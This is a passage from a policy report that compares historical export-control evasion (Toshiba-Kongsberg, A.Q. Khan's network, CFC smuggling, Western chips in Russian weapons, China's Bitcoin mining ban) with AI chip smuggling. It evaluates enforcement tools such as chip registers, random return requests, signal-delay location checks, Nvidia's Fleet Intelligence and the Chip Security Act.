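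In the most famous case, the manufacturer itself lied about what it was exporting. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, exported advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union in 1983 under a contract worth less than $18 million, according to Tech Monitor. The machines could cut much quieter submarine propellers, but the export papers described a far simpler model. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The buyer was Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*.

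The sale was revealed by an employee of the trading company that had helped arrange it, not by customs officers. He wrote to CoCom in 1985, but Toshiba Machine denied his account. Japanese police made arrests only in 1987, after the United States had pressed the matter. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports that a law firm hired by Toshiba then described how machines had been disguised, whistleblowers stifled and records burned.

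The Pentagon claimed that the machines had helped Soviet submarines escape detection, but the Soviet navy had been launching quieter submarines since the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. John Walker, an American navy communications specialist, had also given it a reason to reduce noise by selling it secrets that showed how easily the US Navy could follow its submarines. Engines and gears make noise too, regardless of the propeller. Norwegian police later found that companies in other Western countries had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment. The machines probably did help the shipyards, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the other factors.

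Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* treats the sale as a demonstration of CoCom's shortcomings. That seems fair for a control meant to keep one capability from one navy, since a few machines can cut propellers for a whole fleet. CoCom did better at limiting quantity. Soviet computer makers spent decades copying Western designs and stayed years behind, although central planning explains part of the lag. The Insider also reports that the general technological gap had narrowed significantly by the early 1980s. The total leakage is unknown. The panel for the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) examined classified evidence, but even it warned that political upheaval in the Soviet bloc had made intelligence less available and less reliable.

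### The Khan network

Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope needed for a bomb, so most countries that want a bomb enrich uranium in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, restricts sales of centrifuge parts. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from his employer in the Netherlands in the 1970s and built a network to buy parts for Pakistan's bomb. He later used the network to sell to other countries.

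Khan's first major sale was in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, when Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of centrifuge designs, according to openDemocracy. Iran struggled to buy the parts itself, so in 1993 it began a larger deal for machines and components. The designs were easy to hand over, but building a working centrifuge also requires special materials, precise manufacturing and people who have built one before.

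Khan's network routed shipments through places with weak export laws. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* names Dubai, Malaysia and South Africa, and describes how the network used false end-user documents to get parts there, then secretly sent them on. Khan's associates also had parts made in a Malaysian factory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. Once the network could make its own parts, established suppliers had fewer chances to notice and refuse an order.

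Intelligence agencies broke up Khan's network by infiltrating it. By 2000 American agencies had penetrated at least part of it. In October 2003 they had enough information to stop the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, and Italian authorities seized the cargo at Taranto. Two months later Libya gave up its weapons programme and handed over centrifuge designs and plans for a bomb, some of them in bags from an Islamabad dry cleaner, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*. Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

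British and American agencies waited for better evidence before acting against Khan's network. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* reports that the network sold a set of plans at least 18 months after the agencies had concluded that Khan was running a smuggling ring. Acting earlier might have stopped that sale, but the agencies might then have missed other suppliers and customers.

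The controls had mixed results. Libya never produced a bomb. Iran didn't announce that it had enriched uranium at Natanz until 2006, 19 years after the meeting in Dubai, a delay partly caused by its trouble buying parts. But Khan's material became the foundation of Natanz, and RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* notes that the centrifuge programmes of Iran and his other earlier customer, North Korea, have advanced significantly since the seizure. Both countries kept what they had learned from the network after it was broken up.

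### CFC smuggling and the gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. The European Union banned most CFC production in 1995 and the United States followed in 1996, but developing countries had more time to stop. Air conditioners in old American cars still needed the gas, so smugglers brought it in from countries that still made it. US investigators uncovered a series of illegal shipments centred on Miami, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

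Russia had missed the deadline and was still running seven CFC factories. Down To Earth's *The main source of the illegal trade in ozone-gobbling chemicals* describes them as the probable main sources of some 30,000 tonnes of smuggled gas a year. Other estimates for the mid-1990s range from 20,000 tonnes, in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unfinished Business*, to 38,000, in *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs* by EFCTC, a European industry body. The highest figure equalled 20 per cent of legal trade at the time. But the world had produced about a million tonnes of CFCs a year before the treaty, so smuggling replaced at most about 4 per cent of that.

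The treaty's members were slow to respond and didn't introduce a licensing system for trade until 1997. Donor countries then paid Russia to close its CFC factories, which it did at the end of 2000. Meanwhile, owners scrapped the old refrigerators and cars and bought new ones that used other gases. Smugglers still brought up to 14,000 tonnes into developing countries in 2006, but the market was shrinking.

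The treaty's members reported that CFC production had ended worldwide by 2010. By 2013, however, scientists could see that the concentration of one of these gases, CFC-11, was falling more slowly than before, when it should have been falling faster. A rough calculation shows why this implied hidden production. Around 2019 the atmosphere held about 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight destroys roughly one part in 52 each year:

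5.2 million ÷ 52 = 100,000 tonnes destroyed a year

If the total falls by 1 per cent, or 52,000 tonnes, new emissions must have been 48,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 0.4 per cent, or about 21,000 tonnes, they must have been about 79,000 tonnes. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but there was no reason for them to start leaking more.

The American agency NOAA (2021) gives more careful estimates, based on 13 remote measuring sites and models of the atmosphere:

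| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions (tonnes a year) | From eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| From 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

Researchers measured polluted air at two sites in East Asia and used wind data to trace it, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the global rise, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world are too far from any measuring site.

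The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production* reports that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces confirmed using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. They told the agency's investigators that it made better foam and was typically about $150 a tonne cheaper than the legal alternative, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use*. One factory kept a stock of the legal chemical "just for show" during inspections, and CFC-11 producers moved often to avoid inspectors.

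In 2018, scientists reported the rise in CFC emissions. China then cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to their earlier level. The police could hardly have measured this drop from their seizures. *Crackdown on illegal CFCs*, from the Australian trade association VASA, describes two illegal production sites where officials recovered almost 30 tonnes, while emissions from eastern China fell by about 10,000 tonnes a year.

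The damage should be small if the fall lasts. NOAA expects the episode to add less than 2.5 per cent to the ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere, though the illegal foam will keep leaking for years. Factories are also allowed to make CFCs as an ingredient for other chemicals, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* points to growing unreported production of this kind. The CFC ban has still been the most successful of the five controls.

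### Western chips in Russian missiles

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies restricted exports of electronics and machinery that Russia needs for weapons. They now list 50 types of "common high priority" goods, from chips to machine tools.

Estimates of how far imports fell differ widely. Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, used Russian customs records of individual shipments to track goods on an earlier, slightly shorter version of the list. Average monthly imports of these goods fell from $1.04 billion before the invasion to $565 million in the spring and early summer of 2022. By 2023 they had recovered to $932 million, only 10 per cent below the pre-invasion level.

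The newest figures look much better for the controls. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, published in July by the Kyiv School of Economics, find that imports have fallen by more than half. But they relied on exporting countries' reports, because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data and the unofficial records became incomplete after 2023. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in an earlier edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, warn that this method undercounts evasion, because the United Arab Emirates reports nothing and exports from China and Hong Kong appear to be under-reported. Some of the difference between a tenth and a half may therefore come from incomplete data.

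An independent estimate falls in between. *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compared sanctioned with unsanctioned goods in the customs records, over a wider range of products. Direct imports of sanctioned goods fell by 55 per cent, but rerouting via other countries limited the total fall to 27 per cent through 2023. Russian companies that had depended on these imports produced 14 per cent less.

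All the import figures are in dollars, so they understate the effect of controls when prices rise. If Russia paid 30 per cent more for each item, a 10 per cent fall in spending would mean about 31 per cent fewer goods (0.9 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.69).

Risinger and Hilgenstock also found that Russia paid about 300 per cent more for Chinese goods on the list in 2025 than China's other customers did, or four times the price. This is similar to the markup on a B300 server in Shenzhen. But across all its suppliers, Russia has mostly paid less than 50 per cent above the world price. Both figures can be right because they use different benchmarks, and the results also depend on how the analysts treat extreme prices. CEPII's *Working Around Sanctions* (2025) attributes the general rise in Russian import prices mainly to exporters' higher profit margins, not to the cost of evasion. A high premium may therefore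 show that sellers know Russia has few alternatives, even when the goods are easy to deliver.

Suppliers lose control as goods move along the chain. According to Bilousova and colleagues, at least 44 per cent of the battlefield goods that Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023 came from companies based in the sanctioning countries. Factories in those countries made 21 per cent of the goods, sellers there made only 10 per cent of the final sales, and 5 per cent of the goods were shipped directly from there. Most of the trade passed through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

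Researchers disagree about how much trade reaches Russia through its smaller neighbours. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, describes massive increases in exports to Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, with the extra goods probably ending up in Russia. Risinger and Hilgenstock find little evidence of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs union, which includes all of these countries except Georgia. Both findings could be true, since exports to a small economy can multiply and still replace only part of what Russia lost.

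The controls have made the war more expensive for Russia and hurt its industry, but they haven't stopped it from making weapons. Ukraine's government estimated that Russian missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 at the end of 2023. By then Ukrainian investigators had documented almost 2,800 foreign components in Russian weapons, 95 per cent of them from producers in the sanctioning countries. A missile needs few chips, and a government at war will pay several times the usual price for them.

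### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for a state forbidding a use of computers. Miners run specialised machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle. The winner adds the next block of transactions to a shared record and earns new coins. China wanted to limit financial risk and electricity use. The central government announced a crackdown in May, provinces ordered mines to shut in June, and a nationwide ban followed in September.

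Anyone can estimate the total computing power of the world's miners from the time between blocks. The puzzle's difficulty is set so that a block takes ten minutes on average. If half the machines stop, blocks take about twenty minutes until the difficulty adjusts. By this measure, world mining fell by about half between May and early July 2021, so Chinese miners did switch off a large number of machines.

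The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated China's share of world mining at 46 per cent in April 2021 and at zero in July and August. The estimate rose to 22 per cent in September and was still 21 per cent in January 2022, when the published series ends.

Neither the zero nor the jump is very reliable. Cambridge used the internet addresses of miners in a few large mining pools, which together had well under half of the world's mining power, and miners can hide their location with VPNs. Nobody could have built a fifth of the world's capacity in a month, so Cambridge concluded that many Chinese miners had probably continued in secret and stopped disguising their addresses once they felt safer. The mining data company Hashrate Index later estimated that China had about 14 per cent of the world's mining power in October 2025.

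The ban therefore reduced mining in China by well over half but didn't end it, even though the state controls the electricity grid. It had almost no lasting effect on world mining, which recovered within about six months. Many miners shipped their machines abroad. The American share of world mining rose from 17 per cent in April to 35 per cent in August 2021, and Kazakhstan's more than doubled to 18 per cent.

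AI training would be harder to hide or move in this way. A Bitcoin miner can put ten machines in a shed because the machines hardly need to communicate with each other, unlike the chips in a large training run. Small AI jobs, such as running a finished model, are more like mining.

### How AI chips compare

The five cases are too few and too different to prove a general law, but four features help to explain the results.

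| Case | Few makers? | A by-product outsiders can measure? | Helpful transit states? | Alternatives for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom machine tools | Yes | No | Austria, until US pressure | Worse Soviet machines |
| Khan's centrifuges | Yes, until the network made its own parts | Little before enrichment starts | Dubai, Malaysia | Few |
| CFC smuggling, 1990s | Yes | No sign of who smuggled it | Several | New equipment using other gases |
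| CFC-11, 2012–2019 | No, small hidden plants | Yes, the gas itself | Not needed | A slightly dearer chemical |
| Electronics for Russia | Only for advanced chips | No | Hong Kong, Turkey, the Emirates | Chinese goods for some uses |
| Bitcoin mining in China | Yes, but miners already had the machines | Yes, but it doesn't show where miners are | Not needed | Mining abroad |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | Electricity and heat, but only nearby | Several, under growing US pressure | Scarce Chinese chips, licensed imports, limited renting |

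The main advantage in controlling AI chips is that few companies make them. Khan's associates set up a substitute source of centrifuge parts in Malaysia, but no smuggler can build a substitute for TSMC's factories. Having few makers helps only if somebody tracks the product after the first sale, however. American chip companies couldn't stop distributors from supplying Russia, partly because the companies sell huge numbers of cheap parts through long chains of resellers. Keeping a record of each AI server is much more practical, since each costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the Toshiba case and the allegations against Super Micro's managers are reasons to be cautious about relying on the maker.

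Illicit use of AI chips is much harder to detect from its by-products than illicit use of CFC-11 was. Scientists in other countries could measure the gas without China's permission and later check whether the crackdown had worked. Computation leaves no such trace in the air. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses about 12.5 megawatts before cooling, as much as about 10,000 American homes, so the local power company will notice it. But a factory can use as much, and the meter doesn't show what the chips are computing or whether they were smuggled. Satellite images can help foreign governments find large data centres, but can't identify who owns the chips. Inspecting a suspected site requires the host's consent, which is a problem for any future agreement to limit AI training.

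The record on transit states is more encouraging for the United States. Russian imports of one group of components from India reached $137 million in August 2024, according to Risinger and colleagues. The US Treasury had reportedly just warned Indian banks about this trade, and in September the figure fell to $7 million. Russian imports of mechanical and optical parts from Malaysia fell from $20 million a month to less than $1 million over the following year. A transit state often earns little from diversion compared with its other trade, so it has good reason to give way to American pressure. China differs because it is the destination for AI chips, and pressure on Malaysia can close a route without reducing Chinese demand.

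Legal substitutes make smuggling less attractive, but with AI chips they also undermine the purpose of the controls. Foam makers could switch from CFC-11 for about $150 a tonne, so complying cost them little, and every switch helped the ozone layer. A buyer of AI chips who can't get an equivalent legally has far more to gain from smuggling, as the premium in Shenzhen shows. Better Chinese chips would reduce that premium and might end most of the smuggling, but they would also give China the computing power that the controls are meant to deny it. Licensed sales of American chips have the same drawback, though Washington can decide how many to allow.

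## Which enforcement tools could reduce smuggling?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the main agency responsible for tracking American AI chips after their first sale, and it also polices other exports, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment.

### Investigators and officers abroad

The enforcement unit of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had $122 million and 299 positions in the 2026 fiscal year. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress, agency head Kessler (2026) called these resources "spread too thin" and asked for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. The average agent had 26 cases and 19 leads in mid-2025, according to the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). If the number of agents grew in proportion to the number of positions and the total number of cases stayed the same, each agent would have about 12 cases.

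Congress may provide most of the money BIS requested. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports that BIS as a whole received $235 million for 2026 and requested $450 million for 2027. The Senate's spending bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. But The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October. BIS therefore started the year without the increase.

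The Trump administration points to fines as evidence of tougher enforcement. Penalties for all export violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and Kessler said in July that administrative penalties had already doubled again in 2026. Administrative penalties came to $108 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, and Applied Materials alone agreed to pay $252 million in 2026, which explains the doubling. These totals depend on settlements by a few large companies, so they are a poor measure of the risk to a smuggler with a vacant office.

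BIS officers at American embassies and consulates carry out end-use checks, visits to confirm that a buyer is genuine or that goods are where they should be. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). It had 25 by July 2026 and wants 65. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, and officers abroad did about 88 per cent of them, or roughly 135 for each of 12 officers. These checks covered every kind of controlled product.

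All but 54 of those checks took place after shipment, when a smuggler might already have sent the goods on. Until November 2026 most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore could get AI chips without a licence, so no application prompted an earlier visit. The new licence requirement for five countries lets BIS inspect a buyer's premises before any chips leave the factory. Its officers still need permission to enter a building abroad, whereas local police can enter using their own powers. In May 2026 Taiwanese authorities raided 12 locations in Taiwan's first criminal case over AI chip smuggling, according to The Next Web (2026).

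### Ten tools that don't need a much larger BIS

BIS would be short of staff even if it received its full budget request, so Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for checks that companies or independent auditors could largely carry out themselves. Their paper, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, covers ten that they think could start within about a year, although no accreditation system for such auditors exists yet. The effectiveness ratings below are the researchers' own judgements, not test results.

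| Tool | Where it acts on the route | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Sale and shipment | Low | Forged papers |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Before the sale | Low | Front companies with a plausible business |
| Deeper checks on the buyer's ownership | Before the sale | Medium | Incomplete company data |
| Independent audits of sellers' checks | After the checks | Medium | Sellers may leave out customers |
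| On-site inspections | After delivery | High | Cost, staged evidence |
| Fixed cameras | After installation | Medium | Faked video |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | After delivery | Medium | Faked video |
| Random requests to return a chip | After delivery | High | Needs a register of owners |
| Location checks by signal delay | After installation | High | Can't see chips in transit |
| Audits of computing sold by cloud companies | During use | Medium | Customers can split work among providers |

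The checks that the paper rates highest all examine the chips themselves. Checks on documents and companies rate lower because smugglers can prepare for them, as Greg Lui allegedly did with his compliance forms. But they are the only checks in the table that can stop a sale, because the others begin after the buyer has the chips.

### Liability and rewards

Sellers would check buyers more carefully if they had more to lose. Under the current rules, Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what a reseller does with their products unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Knowledge covers more than an outright admission by the reseller. A warning sign, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, obliges the seller to ask questions, and a company can't protect itself by discouraging its sales staff from hearing the answers. According to a letter to Nvidia that the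 Senate Banking Committee published in June 2026, BIS may punish a company more heavily for deliberately ignoring warning signs.

A stricter law could penalize sellers for every diverted server, even if they didn't know about the diversion. Sellers would then have good reason to visit customers after delivery, but also to turn away small, honest buyers in Southeast Asia whom they couldn't afford to visit. It would be fairer to punish sellers for skipping specific checks, provided that BIS makes clear what those checks are. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that official training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* finds nothing in BIS's budget statement about better guidance for businesses.

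Informants can report smuggling at any stage of the route, because somebody has to order, repack, store and carry the servers. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and bar employers from punishing staff who make one. The House of Representatives still had to approve the bill.

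Under this formula, an informant in a case the size of Applied Materials' would earn between $25 million and $76 million, which could persuade a well-paid manager to risk a career. A tip about a front company might earn nothing, because such companies often have no assets to pay a fine. A fixed minimum reward would solve this problem and cost little compared with the value of the servers involved.

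### Registers, inspections and return requests

Inspectors need to know which chips a data centre should have. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these record what companies have shipped over the years, not what each site holds today. Only data centres in a special authorisation programme must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of chips' serial numbers and owners. Foreign resellers and governments would have to help keep it up to date, and not all of them would agree.

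With a register, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. If a company has diverted a share *d* of its chips and BIS requests *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one diverted chip is:

1 − (1 − d)^n

If a company has diverted 5 per cent of its chips, 60 requests would give a 95 per cent chance of covering at least one diverted chip. If the share were 37 per cent, about the proportion of Megaspeed's processors that Nvidia had not located, ten requests would give a 99 per cent chance.

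Owners already take servers apart for repairs, though they would object to doing so for inspections. One American research centre with 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare chip while it examined the original. A smuggler might fly a single chip back from China in time for an inspection, but to return ten or 60, the smuggler would have to persuade buyers to dismantle servers they had paid for and get the chips through customs again.

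Inspections are a better choice where inspectors can settle the question during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the replica servers in the Super Micro case that inspectors should check the identity of everyone they meet against a list supplied beforehand, look for tampered stickers and confirm that the machines work. The best test is to have a running chip prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it, since stickers are easy to copy.

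Inspecting a server room by live video is cheaper than visiting it, but AI can now generate convincing footage of one in real time. An auditor can make faking harder by asking an employee to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The same secret key allows an inspector to check a chip's location from another country. The test works as follows:

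1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server confirms the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal can travel faster than light, so the round-trip time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Singapore is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back, even at the speed of light (300,000 km a second). Light in ordinary optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, so the round trip takes 26 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight cable. A chip that responds to a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds must be within 750 km of it and can't be in Shenzhen.

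A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. Signing takes time, cables follow indirect routes and networks get congested, so a chip across the strait in Johor might sometimes take 40 milliseconds to reply. These delays only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

The inspector still has to choose a cut-off for the response time. A limit of 30 milliseconds would tolerate poor connections in Malaysia, but a chip in Shenzhen with a fast, direct line could also pass. A limit below 17 milliseconds would rule out a chip in Shenzhen whatever cable the owner used. Even a strict limit may not be enough close to China, because the Chinese city of Nanning is only about 330 km from Hanoi and a chip there could answer a Hanoi server within 5 milliseconds. Measurements from several servers would narrow down the location.

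The system would be cheap to run. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of trusted servers. At the price Lui allegedly paid, $12.5 million would buy about 44 servers. Researchers have built a rudimentary version of the system for the H100.

### What a location check can't show

A chip in Johor passes the test whether its user is a Malaysian bank or a developer in Hangzhou, so checks on cloud customers remain necessary. The test also can't find a chip that never connects to the internet. BIS could investigate when new chips fail to report within, say, 60 days of delivery. But some of these chips will be in storage or awaiting installation, and the diverted ones may have been in China for weeks by then.

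The method relies on the chip keeping its key secret. If someone extracted the key, another computer near the trusted server could answer in the chip's place. An attacker who took control of a trusted server could also falsify the measurements. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge several such weaknesses but still rate the method as highly effective, which they define as difficult to evade even for well-resourced, state-linked buyers. That seems generous for a system nobody has tested against such a buyer. The rating is more convincing for commercial smugglers, because extracting keys from thousands of chips would add cost and technical risk to a trade that now mainly needs money and false papers.

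More ambitious hardware could deal with silent chips. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms into four levels of readiness, from currently deployable to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records and coarse monitoring of electricity use are ready now. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the data centre cooperated. Meters inside the chip that count its operations still need research and development.

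One proposed meter gives a chip a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until the owner obtains a new licence, so a smuggled chip would eventually become useless even if nobody found it. The design spreads up to 10,000 security blocks over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

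Protecting the meter from an owner with physical possession of the chip and plenty of time would be much harder. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and people with access to the chip's control software can reach them. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even if work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the meters wouldn't be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest. More generally, Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed.

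### Nvidia's software

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and monitors more than 100,000 processors. That is a small fraction of the tens of millions that Nvidia says are in service in approved countries. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

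Nvidia says the customer installs a small program on each server that sends it readings on power, temperature, use and faults. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the program also checks the cryptographic key. It can monitor H100s and H200s, which smugglers have moved in large numbers, but it cannot verify them this way.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses both server data and signal delay to judge location, but Nvidia's technical description doesn't mention delay. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how location is checked. A smuggler could also leave the program off servers bound for China. Nvidia would notice only if it compared the machines that report with the machines it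 sold, which is another reason for a register.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act wasn't yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

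The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a location check based on signal delay, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections and written assurances from companies as alternatives. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill accepts existing security practices, lets the department waive some requirements and doesn't force companies to build in tracking or a remote off-switch. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

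The bill could therefore lead to anything from continuous location checks to additional paperwork that smugglers could falsify. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a layperson's reading of the committee text, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which gives owners time to prepare. The Super Micro case supports this objection. The Commerce Department could still require random visits in the detailed rules.

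In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible, but not the claim that it is untested against smugglers.

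### Objections to tracking chips

Security engineers worry that any new channel into a chip gives attackers another way in, but the danger depends on what the channel can do. A location check only has to sign a number. Nvidia says its program can't change anything on the server, and it has published the code for others to inspect. In a statement to Wccftech, reported in *NVIDIA Will Now Let Data Center Customers Track Their Entire AI GPU*, the company denied that its location service includes a "kill switch". A usage allowance is riskier, because a flaw or a political dispute could shut down a foreign hospital's computers. The case for location checks is therefore much stronger than the case for remote control.

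Tracking also raises privacy concerns. A data centre's address is hardly secret, but a record of how busy its chips are could reveal how well the operator's business is doing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects this information because it is also a maintenance tool. A law requiring tracking could limit the data collected to each chip's identity and response time.

Foreign customers may distrust chips that report to an American company. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, and buyers elsewhere could turn to Huawei for similar reasons. For now Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia's, so most of these buyers would have to accept the tracking, though they will have less need to as Chinese chips improve. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the new export rules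 risk "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

No tracking rule can recover the chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install new software. These chips also won't wear out soon if the low replacement rate at the American research centre is typical. But they will gradually matter less as newer chips outperform them, so a rule that stopped the smuggling of new chips would still help.

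### Which tools would have caught the known cases?

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for most of the alleged diversion, so the most valuable tools are those that work on large buyers with declared sites. A stricter inspection of Company-1's warehouse would have exposed the replica servers. Location checks would also have detected a problem, because a replica has no key and the real servers would either not have responded or have been too far away. Deeper checks by the seller would probably have failed, because two of the manufacturer's managers allegedly helped prepare the false records.

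An alarm would have come too late for some of the servers, because at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in about three weeks, before most customers would have finished installing them. But Company-1 placed orders over two years, so the manufacturer could have stopped much of the trade by refusing each new order until the previous servers had passed a location check. Post-delivery checks don't raise the share of shipments seized, but they raise the risk of punishment and limit how many servers a smuggler can get.

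Random return requests would have helped in the Megaspeed case whether or not the company is innocent. If the missing processors were in storage, the company could have produced them. A few failed requests would have given BIS much better evidence than a gap of 50,000 processors in Nvidia's catalogue.

Lui's 27 servers were supposed to be in Malaysia, so a location check or a visit would probably have revealed the alleged diversion within months. Hsu and the Tampa defendants would have been harder to catch this way because they bought their chips inside the United States. The Chip Security Act covers chips that go abroad, and a smuggler who hides an export won't add a tracking mechanism to the chips. Catching these defendants would have required tracking in every chip the makers sell, or a supplier that visited Hao Global's vacant office before shipping $10.8 million worth of hardware.

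Location checks would not have helped in the remaining cases. Huawei designed the dies that TSMC made for Huawei's front companies, so the dies would have contained no American tracking. BIS has since required chip factories to report quarterly on certain design customers, which makes such front companies easier to notice. Applied Materials knew where its machines were going, so only an informant, an audit or the fear of a penalty could have stopped the shipments. The couriers in Hong Kong carry memory stacks taken from processors too weak to need a licence, and the stacks have no key to check. To stop them, South Korea or the United States would have to base export controls for the whole package on its memory as well as its processor.

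## Why do governments tolerate evasion?

Location checks and surprise inspections work only if a government wants to use them. In some of the largest cases, officials suspected diversion long before they acted. The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 but didn't blacklist the company until November 2026. A Malaysian official allegedly learned about Greg Lui's 27 servers in March 2024. A shortage of investigators explains some of these delays. Realism, a major school of thought in international relations, suggests that governments also have reasons to tolerate evasion.

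### The realist argument

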